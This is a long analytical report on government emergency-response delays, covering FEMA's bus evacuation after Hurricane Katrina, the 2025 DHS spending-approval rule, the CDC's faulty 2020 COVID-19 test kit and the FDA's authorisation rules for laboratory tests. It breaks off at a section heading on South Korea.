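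During the weekend before the storm, a FEMA official who had attended the workshop warned the Department of Transportation that it might have to find 1,000 to 2,000 buses. The department asked its contractor how many were available but could not order any, because FEMA had not authorised it to. On Sunday morning Patrick Rhode, FEMA's acting deputy director, asked colleagues whether the state or city had requested help with evacuation. He added that FEMA needed 72 hours and "we don't have it", but nobody appears to have followed up.

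On Monday Governor Kathleen Blanco asked Brown for 500 buses, and he agreed. According to her office, he said they were on standby. None had come by Tuesday morning, so she asked again, and he agreed again. That night Chertoff believed that about 450 buses were on their way, but FEMA had not yet ordered any. It sent the Department of Transportation a mission assignment for the buses at 1:45 a.m. on Wednesday, about 36 hours after Brown's first promise. Brown could not explain the delay. FEMA's staff at the Superdome had trouble reaching their superiors in Baton Rouge, which may have contributed to it.

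FEMA ordered 455 buses. Smith said "some bean counter" at FEMA headquarters had decided 500 was too many for the number of people left in the city. But a state log records a verbal request for 455 buses 15 minutes before FEMA sent the order, so the state may have accepted the lower number by then.

The Department of Transportation dispatched the first 50 buses within about two hours of receiving the order. According to the department's timeline, the first reached LaPlace, a town west of New Orleans, at about 6:30 a.m., but the Senate's chapter says elsewhere that buses only began arriving there at about 5 p.m. A few picked up people from highway overpasses that evening. On Thursday morning, buses arrived in large numbers at a hotel beside the Superdome. Between 20,000 and 30,000 people had been living in the stadium without electricity or working plumbing.

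| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Planners identify the need for buses in July | Before the storm | None |
| Recognition | Levees fail early on Monday, August 29 | Blanco asks for 500 buses, early Monday afternoon | About 8 hours |
| Escalation | Blanco's request | It reaches Brown directly | Almost none |
| Authorisation | Brown hears the request and agrees | FEMA issues the mission assignment, 1:45 a.m. on Wednesday | About 36 hours |
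| Delivery | The mission assignment | Buses reach the Superdome in large numbers, Thursday morning | About 30 hours |

The Department of Transportation could not act on Brown's promise, so the 36 hours count as authorisation lag. They make up more than half of the time between Blanco's request and the buses' arrival. If FEMA had issued the order on Monday afternoon and delivery had taken just as long, the evacuation could have begun on Tuesday night. The head of Louisiana's National Guard testified that his soldiers could have got people onto buses on any day that week. But the passengers would also have needed somewhere to go, and Texas did not agree to open the Houston Astrodome to them until Wednesday morning.

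The state and the city had also failed to prepare. Louisiana had made its transportation department responsible for evacuation in April 2005, but the department's secretary thought it was unsuited to the job and did nothing to get ready. The governor's staff began calling school districts for buses on Tuesday but had no power to seize them until Blanco signed an order on Wednesday. That morning, one of her aides, who had heard about a FEMA plan to use helicopters instead, sent an e-mail reading "NO MORE CALLS FOR BUSES!" but reversed the instruction later that day.

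As many as 200 of New Orleans's own transit buses were parked on dry ground at a wharf in the city, but city officials believed they were flooded. On Sunday a federal transport official had written in an e-mail that the buses were going to the docks, and a colleague had forwarded it to the Homeland Security Operations Center. The road to the wharf stayed open all week, but nobody tried to get drivers there until Thursday.

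### Two people in charge

Several bodies also shared authority over the federal response, and none was accepted as directing it. On Tuesday, August 30, Chertoff signed a memorandum meant to clarify matters. It declared Katrina an "Incident of National Significance", but the storm had automatically become one on Saturday, when Bush declared an emergency. Chertoff said he knew this and had only wanted a written record before a cabinet meeting. But Robert Stephan, who had led the drafting of the National Response Plan, had the impression that the secretary's staff did not realise their mistake until he told them.

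The memorandum also appointed Brown as principal federal official, about 36 hours after the storm struck. Under the plan, this made him the lead federal official but gave him no power to direct other federal officials, including Lokey, the federal coordinating officer. Lokey's job, established by the Stafford Act, was also to coordinate federal help. Alabama's emergency director told senators that Louisiana had "two people in charge".

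Chertoff argued that he had not needed to appoint Brown sooner, because Brown was already the third-ranking official in the department. Brown thought the post of principal federal official was "silly" and added a layer of bureaucracy. He remained director of FEMA, although the plan barred a principal federal official from holding another job that could distract him. Chertoff's deputy replied that the two jobs were effectively the same in a hurricane. That was true only while FEMA's director had no other disaster to handle, and a minor earthquake struck California that Thursday.

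Brown also kept bypassing Chertoff to deal with the White House, conduct that *Federal Preparations* calls insubordinate. This left Chertoff poorly informed. He could activate the annex and call on other departments, but he needed to know what FEMA had failed to deliver.

Mississippi managed better under the same plan. Carwile and the state's emergency director, Robert Latham, worked side by side from the Saturday before the storm and made every major decision together. After two or three days of what Latham called "chaos", they had a working joint command. Louisiana brought in consultants a few days after the storm to teach its staff the basics of the command system, and it did not produce its first joint action plan with FEMA until September 14. Mississippi's officials had more training, but they also had an easier task because no major city in their state was under water.

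Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard replaced Brown as principal federal official in September. About three weeks later, he also became federal coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. Combining the roles ended the overlap, but Carwile thought it damaged the arrangement in Mississippi, where the coordinating officer needed to work closely with the state.

### Who should command the troops

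Blanco and Bush disagreed over command of the National Guard. Guard soldiers normally serve under their governor and can help the police. Active-duty troops serve under the president, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars them from enforcing the law. The president can override that restriction by invoking the Insurrection Act, but doing so against a governor's wishes is very risky politically.

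On Friday, September 2, Bush met Blanco aboard Air Force One and asked her to agree to a single military command. That night the White House sent her a draft agreement under which Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, who already led the active-duty troops, would also command Louisiana's National Guard. He would answer to the president for the active-duty troops and to the governor for the Guard. Blanco refused on Saturday morning. Bush then sent about 7,000 more active-duty troops and left the Guard under her control.

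The White House wanted one commander because the response was disorganised and reports of violence were alarming. Some evidence supported its concern about disorganisation. The head of Louisiana's Guard had asked for troops through several channels, and the requests for large numbers of active-duty soldiers did not go through FEMA or the Pentagon's coordinator in the state.

Blanco replied that she had asked for more troops, not for a new commander. The Guard was already rescuing people and restoring order, and she saw no reason to change its leadership midway. She also suspected that the White House wanted to make her look responsible for the failures. Under full federal control, Guard soldiers could have lost their police powers, although the dual command was designed to avoid this.

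Blanco had the better case on speed, because Bush could have sent the troops earlier without taking over the Guard, which is how he eventually sent them. State and federal officials also cooperated without the agreement. On Wednesday Blanco had asked Honoré to coordinate the evacuation, and one of his generals set up the convoys of buses. On Friday the Guard secured the convention center in less than 15 minutes, and the next day the 19,000 people there left within eight hours.

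In 2006 Congress gave presidents wider power to use troops after natural disasters, but it repealed the change in 2008 after governors objected. A 2011 law made it the usual arrangement for the National Guard and federal troops, when they work together, to serve under a dual-status commander whom both the governor and the federal government accept.

### Why the Coast Guard could start at once

The Coast Guard rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people after Katrina. It rescued about 24,000 from immediate danger, many from rooftops, and helped evacuate about 9,000 from hospitals and nursing homes. Its helicopters began lifting people out on Monday afternoon, while FEMA and the state were still discussing buses.

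Coast Guard crews could act without a request. Federal law allows the Coast Guard to "perform any and all acts necessary" to rescue people endangered by a flood. Under its principle of on-scene initiative, the person in command at the scene should act on their own judgement without waiting for detailed orders. The crews had their own aircraft and boats, which they had moved out of the storm's path beforehand, and they had practised their hurricane plans.

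Letting helicopter pilots decide for themselves carries little risk, because a pilot who lands on the wrong roof wastes only a few minutes and some fuel. Moving tens of thousands of people to another state is harder to leave to individual initiative, because it needs drivers, escorts and shelters that different organisations control. The limits of the Coast Guard's approach became clear on the highway overpasses where rescuers from several agencies left people. At one of the largest, food, water and medicine ran short. The local sheriff learned only by chance that thousands of people were stranded on the highway.

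### Whether Homeland Security weakened FEMA

President Jimmy Carter created FEMA as an independent agency in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. It became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. The government had reorganised it three times since 2002, according to a February 2006 memo from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

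Many critics blamed the move for FEMA's failure. According to the additional views in *Hurricane Katrina*, Brown told Bush after the 2004 Asian tsunami that the agency could not cope with a disaster on that scale. He asked for more money, but the department did not provide enough. About 17 percent of FEMA's posts were vacant when Katrina struck. Its national response teams, which had 125 to 175 members each shortly after September 11, had shrunk to about 25.

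These facts show that FEMA was weak in 2005, but they do not prove that independence would have prevented this. FEMA was independent in 1992, when its response to Hurricane Andrew in Florida was also notoriously slow. The Coast Guard joined the department in the same year as FEMA and performed well. One difference is that Congress had required the department to keep the Coast Guard's functions and capabilities intact. FEMA's loss of money and staff therefore seems a more likely cause of its weakness than the move into the department.

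The senators' report, *Hurricane Katrina*, recommended that Congress abolish FEMA and create a stronger agency inside the department. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft* objected to parts of the committee's proposals and argued that over-centralising the response was the least effective way to handle a large disaster. The bus episode doesn't completely support either side, because local officials had failed to prepare and FEMA then failed to send what it had promised.

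The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006 kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but protected it from further dismantling. It requires FEMA's administrator to have experience in emergency management and lets the administrator advise the president directly, as Brown had tried to do without his superior's knowledge. It also allows FEMA to send aid without a specific request when needed to save lives, so such aid no longer depends on the secretary activating an annex.

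FEMA's later record is mixed. Before Hurricane Sandy came ashore in 2012, FEMA moved staff and supplies into place and Obama declared emergencies. The response was generally faster than after Katrina. The response to Hurricane Maria in 2017 was much worse. FEMA had already used most of the supplies in its Puerto Rico warehouse for Hurricane Irma two weeks earlier, so permission to send help early was of little use. The agency acknowledged the next year that it had underestimated what the island would need.

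### The $100,000 rule

In June 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ordered that she personally approve any department spending above $100,000. The department had previously reviewed contracts and grants above $25 million. About 1 percent of its contracts since January 2025 exceeded the old threshold and about 31 percent exceeded the new one, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Spokesman-Review's *Internal memos hint at Mullin’s first changes as DHS secretary*. The order was meant to control costs, but FEMA routinely spends more than $100,000 on a single task.

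Flash floods struck central Texas on July 4 and killed more than 120 people. Four FEMA officials told Cohen and Williams that the rule hindered the response almost immediately (*FEMA's response to Texas flood slowed by Noem's cost controls*). SAN's *Texas floods test FEMA's future amid Trump reforms* reported that search and rescue crews were delayed by more than 72 hours. Noem called such claims false and said other parts of her department had reached Texas within hours.

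David Richardson, FEMA's acting head at the time, has since given an account that partly supports each side. In ABC News' *Former FEMA administrator speaks out about Kristi Noem's downfall, deadly Texas flooding* (2026), he said that Texas got what it needed, but only because he "overrode DHS headquarters and sent the support anyhow". He was promoting a book and had his own conduct to defend, but he would have had no reason to override headquarters if the rule had been harmless. The delay probably caused few deaths, because most of the victims died in the first hours, before crews from other states could have arrived. The same delay would have caused far more deaths in a slower flood like the one in New Orleans.

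The rule's effects on recovery are better documented. Democrats on the Senate's homeland security committee found that the rule had delayed at least 1,000 FEMA contracts, grants or disaster payments by September 2025. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, rescinded it on April 1, 2026. About $2.2 billion in recovery and prevention money was waiting for approval that day, according to the Associated Press' *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026). Townhall's *This Is What Markwayne Mullin Has Been Up to* (2026) reports that contracts above $25 million now need the deputy secretary's approval. That is roughly the original threshold, although a large disaster could still produce contracts above it.

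FEMA had also lost more than a fifth of its workforce under Noem. In August 2025 more than 180 current and former employees warned Congress that the agency was heading for another failure on the scale of Katrina. Fourteen of those who signed by name were placed on leave and returned to work only in April 2026 (Cohen, *FEMA reinstates whistleblowers as Trump administration reverses Noem’s policies*, 2026). In September a federal judge ruled that the department had "unlawfully ordered" FEMA to halve its staff, but Mullin defended a smaller workforce and said technology would help it cope (Heckman, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*, 2026).

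Mullin wants FEMA to act less as a first responder and more as a source of money for states, according to CBS News' *New DHS chief Markwayne Mullin visits town devastated by Hurricane Helene*. States would then depend more on the president's disaster declaration, which releases that money. An Associated Press analysis found that President Donald Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid, as KGTV reported in *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026). In September 2026 states still did not know what help they could count on, according to Alex Brown's *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (2026).

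## The CDC's faulty COVID-19 test kit, January to February 2020

The CDC had a working test for the new coronavirus within about a week of seeing its genetic sequence, according to the agency's *Initial Public Health Response and Interim Clinical Guidance*. In early February 2020, it sent kits based on that test to public health laboratories nationwide, and most of those that tried the kits found that one component failed. The CDC did not allow the laboratories to leave out that component until February 26. Until then, only the CDC and a handful of other laboratories could test anyone.

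### How the test works

A polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test finds a virus by copying its genetic material. The coronavirus stores its genes as RNA, so an enzyme first converts them to DNA. Two short strands of DNA, called primers, attach to opposite ends of a chosen stretch, and another enzyme copies what lies between them. Each round of heating and cooling can double the number of copies. A third strand, the probe, attaches between the primers and releases a glowing dye as the enzyme copies past it. If the glow crosses a set threshold within 40 rounds, that stretch counts as present.

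Forty perfect doublings would turn one molecule into about a trillion. The CDC test's designers, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), report in *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* that it could reliably detect as few as five copies of the viral material. This sensitivity makes contamination a serious hazard, because a few stray molecules in the chemicals can produce a glow.

The kit tested for three stretches of one viral gene. Two of them, N1 and N2, were specific to the new virus. The third, N3, also occurs in related viruses, including the one that causes SARS, and the designers added it partly so that the test would still work if the virus mutated. A sample was positive only if the test detected all three stretches and negative if it detected none. Any other result was inconclusive, and the laboratory had to repeat the test. The kit also tested for a human gene, to show that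 the swab had picked up cells from the patient.

Every run also needed a positive control, which contained copies of the viral stretches and should always glow, and a negative control, which contained water instead of a patient's sample and should stay dark. If the water glows, either stray genetic material has contaminated the chemicals or the chemicals are reacting with one another. The laboratory then cannot tell whether a glow from a patient's sample comes from the virus. Public laboratories had to show that the controls gave the right results before using the kit on patients.

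### From design to workaround

The CDC assigned the test's design to its small Respiratory Virus Diagnostic Laboratory, led by Stephen Lindstrom. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 10, and the team ordered primers and probes the same day from the CDC's core laboratory, which makes such materials for the rest of the agency. The team had no virus samples for checking the test, so it also needed synthetic copies of the viral genes. The core laboratory delivered the copies on January 14, according to BuzzFeed News, which obtained interview notes from an inquiry by lawyers at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of the CDC and the FDA. On January 20 the test confirmed the first known American case.

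The FDA authorised the kit for use outside the CDC on February 4, and the CDC began shipping it the next day. By February 8, the director of New York City's public health laboratory was receiving panicked e-mails from colleagues whose results made no sense. Lindstrom told the HHS lawyers that N3 had failed in 36 of the 48 laboratories that tried to verify it. It was giving a positive signal in water that contained no virus. A few laboratories also had trouble with N1. The CDC stopped shipping the kit that weekend. On Monday, February 10, it called an emergency meeting of the three laboratories that made the kit.

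The CDC suspected contamination, and on February 16 and 17 engineers took apart and sterilised the equipment in two rooms of the core laboratory. The FDA then sent Timothy Stenzel, who ran its diagnostics office, to Atlanta. He arrived on Saturday, February 22, but security guards would not let him in because it was a weekend, and he had to wait until Sunday. By February 25 he was urging the CDC to hand manufacturing to a private company.

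On February 26 the CDC told laboratories that they could ignore N3 and use the rest of the kit. When Lu and colleagues reinterpreted the results of 2,437 specimens without N3, only one result changed, from inconclusive to negative.

The CDC could probably have tried this sooner. Most of the early failures involved N3, and nobody had reported a false signal from N2. But on February 10 the agency had fewer patient results to compare, and it could not yet be sure that N1 was reliable.

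### Contamination and a design flaw

The best evidence about the technical faults comes from a study by CDC scientists, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) real-time* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). They ran the test repeatedly on water, using chemicals from the faulty kits and from other batches, then sequenced the DNA in the samples that glowed.

The kit's N1 chemicals were contaminated. They gave a false signal in 2 percent of the water samples, while an earlier batch gave none. The false signals came from a piece of viral sequence with four single-letter differences from the real virus. The same differences appeared in a synthetic template that the CDC had made at about the same time as the kits, so the contamination had not come from a patient's sample.

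N3 had a design flaw, and Lee and colleagues found no contaminating template in it. One end of the N3 probe could stick to the end of a primer, and the enzyme then copied the joined strands and released the dye. The same thing happened with N3 chemicals from an outside company, which is strong evidence that contamination wasn't the cause.

The design flaw doesn't fully explain why the first kits failed so often. The kits' N3 chemicals gave false signals in 97 percent of the water samples, compared with 0.5 to 2 percent for N3 chemicals from the other two sources. The scientists found that the problem grew worse as the kits aged, and suspected that storing the ingredients together and repeatedly freezing and thawing them contributed. They said they did not know what determined the rate of false signals.

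The designers may have missed the flaw because it rarely caused false signals in fresh chemicals. None of the 185 negative controls they ran alongside patients' samples gave a signal. If the flaw had caused one false signal in every 200 tests, they would have expected about one, so seeing none would not have been surprising.

The HHS lawyers instead concluded in their June 2020 summary that contamination in Lindstrom's laboratory had probably caused the problem with N3. Stenzel had told them that staff there handled virus samples and positive controls in the main room and could have carried traces into the smaller rooms where others worked on the kit. Three CDC employees disputed this account to BuzzFeed News, and the interview notes record the lawyers' impressions rather than exact quotations. The later sequencing is better evidence, and it suggests that N3's design was the cause.

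The genetic differences identify the contaminant but don't show where it got into N1, which is less certain. A CDC laboratory official argued in an e-mail that the contamination came from the core laboratory, which had made both the N1 chemicals and the synthetic viral genes. Lee and colleagues thought it more likely that the template got into N1 during quality checks in another laboratory, where both were present. Jan Pohl, who headed the core laboratory's branch, co-wrote the study, so the CDC was partly investigating itself.

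### Why the kits still went out

In an internal root-cause analysis, the CDC examined why nobody had caught the problem before the kits left Atlanta. NPR's *Early CDC Coronavirus Test Came With Inconsistent Instructions* (2021) reports that the agency blamed "inadequate document control", meaning that several versions of the instructions were circulating at once.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), found about four different sets of quality-control procedures. The CDC used one to check the first small batch, described another in its application to the FDA, submitted a third to its own compliance office and included a fourth in its instructions to public laboratories. Staff stored documents in two incompatible computer systems and could not tell which versions were current.

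The first quality check on the finished kits used the wrong procedure. On February 6 a scientist repeated the check with the right one, and the result suggested that 33 percent of the kits could fail, according to NPR's *CDC Report*. The CDC neither recalled the kits nor warned the laboratories. Three officials told NPR that this was Lindstrom's decision. The agency had set no maximum failure rate, so he had to judge for himself. Officials thought he had either distrusted the result or found it acceptable. He has not explained the decision publicly.

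NPR's report that there was time to stop the kits before they went out is doubtful, because shipping began on February 5 and the root-cause analysis found that staff noticed the discrepancy only after the kits had left. The CDC could still have telephoned the laboratories, but a warning on February 6 would have saved only about two days, since the laboratories discovered the problem themselves by February 8. Using the right procedure from the start might have saved much more time, because the CDC could have begun fixing the kit before the FDA authorised it.

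### One laboratory with too many jobs

Lindstrom had led the successful effort to create a test for the H1N1 flu pandemic in 2009, but he did that in the CDC's influenza laboratory, which makes a flu test every year and has staff for each stage of the work. His new laboratory did research, and before the COVID-19 pandemic it had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. It had no written procedures for making a test kit, so he had to write them while making one.

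On January 15 he told his managers that he needed about 20 more people, including specialists in manufacturing and quality control. He got about 13, some of them part-time. CDC staff told the HHS Office of Inspector General that he had pleaded for help from other parts of the agency, some of which were trying to "keep their own teams together". He therefore both managed and worked on every stage of the kit's development. When the kits failed, he also had to find out why. Nobody independent of the design was responsible for deciding whether the kit was good enough to send.

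The shortage of space also created a risk that the synthetic viral material and the test chemicals would contaminate each other. The core laboratory did not normally make both at the same time for this reason. But outside manufacturers said they could not supply the viral material for at least two weeks, so Lindstrom's laboratory insisted that the core laboratory make both. The core laboratory used separate machines in separate rooms to reduce the risk. BuzzFeed News reported that the CDC had also made both in one laboratory for its 2012 test for MERS, another coronavirus disease, and that contamination had initially spoiled that test too.

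Managers often asked for updates, but mostly about when the kit would be ready. The auditors found no record that any manager had reviewed the science or approved the plan, which had no milestones. Leaders of the center that oversaw the laboratory said they trusted its scientists because most of the leaders were not scientists. After the whole agency took over the response on January 21, a laboratory task force passed on progress reports but did not supervise the work. When Stenzel visited a month later, he found no one who could explain the whole process.

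The CDC had published a quality manual for its infectious disease laboratories in 2013 but had set no deadline for adopting it. Lindstrom's laboratory had not put a quality system in place. The agency told the auditors that cost was the main obstacle.

### The CDC's reply

The CDC responded to the audit's six recommendations by listing what it had changed or planned to change, but it neither accepted nor rejected them. Since March 2022, a review board has examined new infectious disease tests before the CDC shares them. Each review includes at least three CDC scientists who did not work on the test, and the board can move faster in an emergency. The CDC also issued guidelines on who is responsible for laboratory work during a response. In August 2023, it said it would soon start enrolling laboratory staff who could be called on in an emergency.

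The CDC can reasonably defend its speed. It supplied kits to 110 public laboratories within four weeks of the genome's publication, and a corrected version by February 28. It says it produced this test faster than earlier ones, even though it had less experience with coronaviruses than with Ebola or Zika.

The HHS Office of Inspector General lists all six recommendations as implemented. It closed four in May 2024 and the last two, on document control and quality management, in January 2025. These reforms address the causes the auditors found, but the CDC has not yet had to rely on them in an emergency as severe as early 2020. The review board will help only if leaders let it hold back a faulty kit even when they are in a hurry.

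### Single source of supply

The CDC's mistake was repairable, but it delayed testing nationwide because the country relied on a single source of supply, with no working substitute. Public laboratories were waiting for the CDC's kit, and the FDA's rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests.

The CDC's test still worked in Atlanta, but the agency could not handle testing for the whole country. From January 18 to February 27 it tested 2,923 specimens from 998 people, or about 71 specimens a day. Hong Kong, with a population of about 7.5 million, was running 700 to 800 tests a day by early February. Each CDC kit held enough material to test about 800 people, so one working kit could have covered most of the patients the agency tested in those six weeks. The faulty kit and narrow rules about who qualified for a test both kept the American numbers low.

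In mid-January the World Health Organization (WHO) published instructions for a possible substitute, a test developed in Germany that dozens of countries used. The CDC was already developing its own test. Xiaoyan Lu, who led the design, told the HHS lawyers that her colleagues thought they could make a better one, as they had for MERS. The auditors noted that US rules for approving tests also influenced the choice.

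The CDC's preference for its own test was defensible, but the agency never checked whether the German test could serve as a backup. Lindstrom did not have the staff to do this, so another laboratory or a company would have had to. The effort would have been small compared with the loss of weeks of testing, and a second test made elsewhere would probably not have had the same faults. The kit's three viral targets offered much less protection than a second test would have. They guarded against mutations in the virus, but they came from the same designers and laboratories. The original instructions also required all three to work, so N3, which was added as a safeguard, became another component that could cause the kit to fail.

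### Where the time went

The table treats the faulty kit, not the arrival of the virus, as the event.

| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The CDC ships the first kits, February 5 | A quality check suggests that a third could fail, February 6 | 1 day |
| Recognition | The quality check, February 6 | The CDC stops shipping, weekend of February 8–9 | 2 to 3 days |
| Escalation | Shipping stops | Emergency meeting of the three laboratories, February 10 | 1 to 2 days |
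| Authorisation | The emergency meeting, February 10 | The CDC lets laboratories leave out N3, February 26 | 16 days |
| Delivery | The decision on N3, February 26 | The CDC has distributed corrected kits, February 28 | 2 days |

The CDC spent part of the 16 days remaking components and searching for contamination, so the delay was not entirely a wait for permission. Laboratories that already had kits could use the N1 and N2 components they had received almost three weeks earlier, without waiting for new kits.

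## FDA authorisation, testing criteria and the laboratories that waited

Public health laboratories began reporting on February 8, 2020 that the CDC's test kit did not work. Another 21 days passed before the FDA let university and hospital laboratories use their own tests. Those laboratories could normally have tested their own patients without the FDA's permission, but they needed it once the emergency was declared.

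### How an emergency added a step

A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. The FDA had long claimed the power to regulate these tests as medical devices but had generally chosen not to. The laboratories still had to meet federal quality standards under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a 1988 law that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services enforce.

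Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) lets the FDA allow the use of a medical product it has not approved. According to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022), Congress created it in 2004, after the 2001 anthrax attacks, mainly so that the government could hand out drugs and vaccines quickly. A manufacturer normally must give reasonable assurance that its product is safe and effective. In an emergency, the FDA needs only a reasonable belief that the product may be effective against a serious or life-threatening disease and that its benefits outweigh its risks. There must also be no adequate approved alternative.

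Alex Azar, the secretary of health and human services, declared a public health emergency on January 31. He made the separate declaration that opened the EUA route for coronavirus tests on February 4, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022). Companies that sell test kits could now offer less evidence, but the FDA expected hospital laboratories to obtain an EUA before using their own coronavirus tests on patients. The laboratories could not use the government's kit instead, because the CDC had said it would not be available in American hospitals.

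The extra step was meant to guard against faulty tests, which can mislead many patients and health officials at once during an epidemic. But nobody seems to have considered how it would affect hospitals. A person familiar with the declaration told The Washington Post (*Inside the coronavirus testing failure*, 2020) that the FDA's career staff had not told Azar or the agency's leaders about the burden on laboratories.

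### The University of Washington's application

Alex Greninger, an assistant director of the University of Washington's clinical virology laboratory in Seattle, started buying supplies for a coronavirus test on January 16. He told The Washington Post that he later spent more than 100 hours on the FDA's forms and data requests. He e-mailed his application on February 18 or 19 (accounts differ).

On February 20 an FDA official replied that the agency had not received the official submission through its Document Control Center. According to Ioffe (2020), in *The Infuriating Story of How the Government Stalled Coronavirus Testing*, Greninger had to copy the files onto a disc and post it to Maryland with a paper copy. He wrote to a colleague, "Repeat after me, emergency."

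The disc probably caused little delay. The FDA said it had promptly reviewed the e-mailed version anyway and found too little evidence that the test would work. It also began accepting applications by e-mail that month.

By Ioffe's account, the FDA asked Greninger on February 24 to check that his test did not react to the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. He asked the CDC for genetic material from the SARS virus, but the CDC refused because access to it was tightly restricted. A laboratory in Texas finally sent him some coronavirus RNA on February 28.

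Samples of the new virus were also scarce, and the lack of them "seriously hampered" the university's attempt to obtain authorisation, according to *Modifying laboratory testing via home brew during the COVID-19 pandemic*. When infected patients appeared in Seattle in the last week of February, the laboratory used their samples to finish checking its test in one weekend. Of the 226 developers that told the HHS Office of Inspector General they had tried to obtain material for checking their tests, 173 found it at least somewhat challenging. A careful laboratory would have wanted such samples even if the FDA had not asked for them, so paperwork explains only part of the delay.

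Meeting the FDA's requirements was still a heavy burden. The Mayo Clinic assigned 15 people to its test, and a third of them dealt only with those requirements. They worked 15-hour days for three weeks.

### How the FDA changed its policy

Public health laboratories could also have applied for EUAs for their own tests, but had not seen the need. Scott Becker, who ran their association, said in The Columbian's *Single point of failure* that the CDC "always had them covered".

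The FDA was slow to learn how serious the problems with the CDC's test kit were. It dealt with test developers and had little contact with the laboratories that used the tests. The CDC told the FDA on February 10 that some laboratories were having problems, but the FDA assumed that dozens of others were testing patients. On February 21 the CDC told the FDA that only seven public health laboratories were using the kit, but that these seven and the CDC's own laboratories in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

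On February 24 Becker's association asked Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, to let its members use their own tests. Hahn replied two days later that false results could do serious harm and that the laboratories were welcome to apply for EUAs.

The next day Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, pressed Azar's chief of staff, Brian Harrison, to speed up approvals. Harrison called officials from the FDA, the CDC and other agencies together at noon and told them to agree on a new plan before they left the meeting. They worked on a memo into the evening. The FDA announced the new policy on February 29, two days after Harrison insisted on a decision.

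Under the policy, any laboratory with CLIA certification for complex tests could validate its own test, notify the FDA and start testing. It then had 15 business days to submit a full EUA request. The FDA also let laboratories use fewer patient samples as evidence and more "contrived" ones, which they make by adding viral material to human specimens.

The University of Washington tested its first 30 patients on March 2 and 202 people two days later. It had run nearly 3,000 tests by March 11, according to KFF Health News' *How Intrepid Lab Sleuths Ramped Up Tests As Coronavirus Closed In*. Few other laboratories could move that fast, because most started developing a test only after the announcement. By late March, 65 laboratories had told the FDA they would use the policy, and 245 had done so by May 11.

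Around March 13 the FDA authorised a Roche test, the first from a big commercial manufacturer and only the third coronavirus test to receive an EUA, after those of the CDC and New York State (KFF Health News' *FDA Grants Emergency Clearance To Quick Virus Test*). On March 16 the FDA let manufacturers sell their tests before it had reviewed them, and let states oversee the laboratories within their borders. Few manufacturers sold tests this way, and one that did found that insurers would not pay for a test without an EUA. Washington State's health department, not the FDA, eventually authorised Greninger's test, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Taking aim*.

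### Who could have a test

The CDC's testing criteria also limited the number of people tested. At first, the agency would test only people with a fever and respiratory symptoms who had travelled from Wuhan. Even the first confirmed American patient, who had visited Wuhan, did not meet the criteria. The CDC tested him only because state officials pushed for it, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *It's just everywhere already*.

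Tests were scarce, so it made sense to start with the most likely cases. But with criteria based on travel, officials could not tell whether the virus was already spreading inside the country. They would find no locally acquired cases as long as they did not look for them, and finding none seemed to justify the criteria.

On February 19, a hospital transferred a seriously ill patient to the UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California. The patient had not been to China or knowingly met anyone infected. UC Davis told its staff that its doctors had asked for a coronavirus test on admission, but that the CDC ordered one only on February 23 because the patient did not fit the criteria. The CDC said that it first heard of the patient on February 23 and agreed to a test that day. Both accounts could be true if the request had stalled with local or state officials. The test came back positive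 on February 26, and the next day the CDC widened its criteria to include severely ill people with no known exposure.

Researchers at the Seattle Flu Study had already spent months collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms, which gave them a way to look for hidden coronavirus cases. Helen Chu, one of the study's leaders, wanted to test the swabs for the virus, and the state's epidemiologist, Scott Lindquist, supported her.

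The study faced three obstacles. Its participants had not given permission for coronavirus tests, its laboratories lacked the CLIA certification needed to report results to patients, and the FDA had not authorised its test. On February 16 a CDC official told the researchers to check with the FDA, but the FDA could not authorise a test in an uncertified laboratory, and certification could take months. Communication was also poor. On February 14 the CDC announced that laboratories in five cities, including Seattle, would test some people outside its criteria. The chief epidemiologist for Seattle's county wrote that day that he knew "nothing about this", according to American Oversight's *More Documents from Washington State During Early Months of Pandemic Reveal Confusion*.

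Chu's team began testing without approval on February 25. It soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled and had no link to a known case. The researchers told local health officials, and the state laboratory confirmed the result on February 28. Lindquist remembered federal officials telling Chu to "cease and desist" in a call that day.

They partly relented a day later and allowed the study to test new samples but not the thousands it had stored. On March 2 the university's ethics board decided it would be unethical not to test and report the results. The researchers then found infections in stored samples going back to at least February 20. On March 9 state regulators, enforcing the federal rules, ordered them to stop testing until they were certified.

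These rules protect people from unreliable diagnoses and from research they have not agreed to. In Seattle they also prevented researchers from finding out whether the virus was spreading in the city, even though this did not require using test results to treat anyone. Officials could have asked the ethics board in early February whether the emergency justified testing the samples for that purpose. The board's decision in March suggests that it might have agreed.

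Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, later insisted that "we were never blind" to the spread of the virus. POGO's *CDC Whistleblower Identified the Fatal Flaw in Testing Years Ago* reports that he cited a CDC study that found too little disease before February 28 to show up in emergency department records. Such records can easily miss a small outbreak. The study also used tests of stored samples, including some from the Seattle Flu Study, which federal officials had told to stop testing.

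### South Korea's ten days

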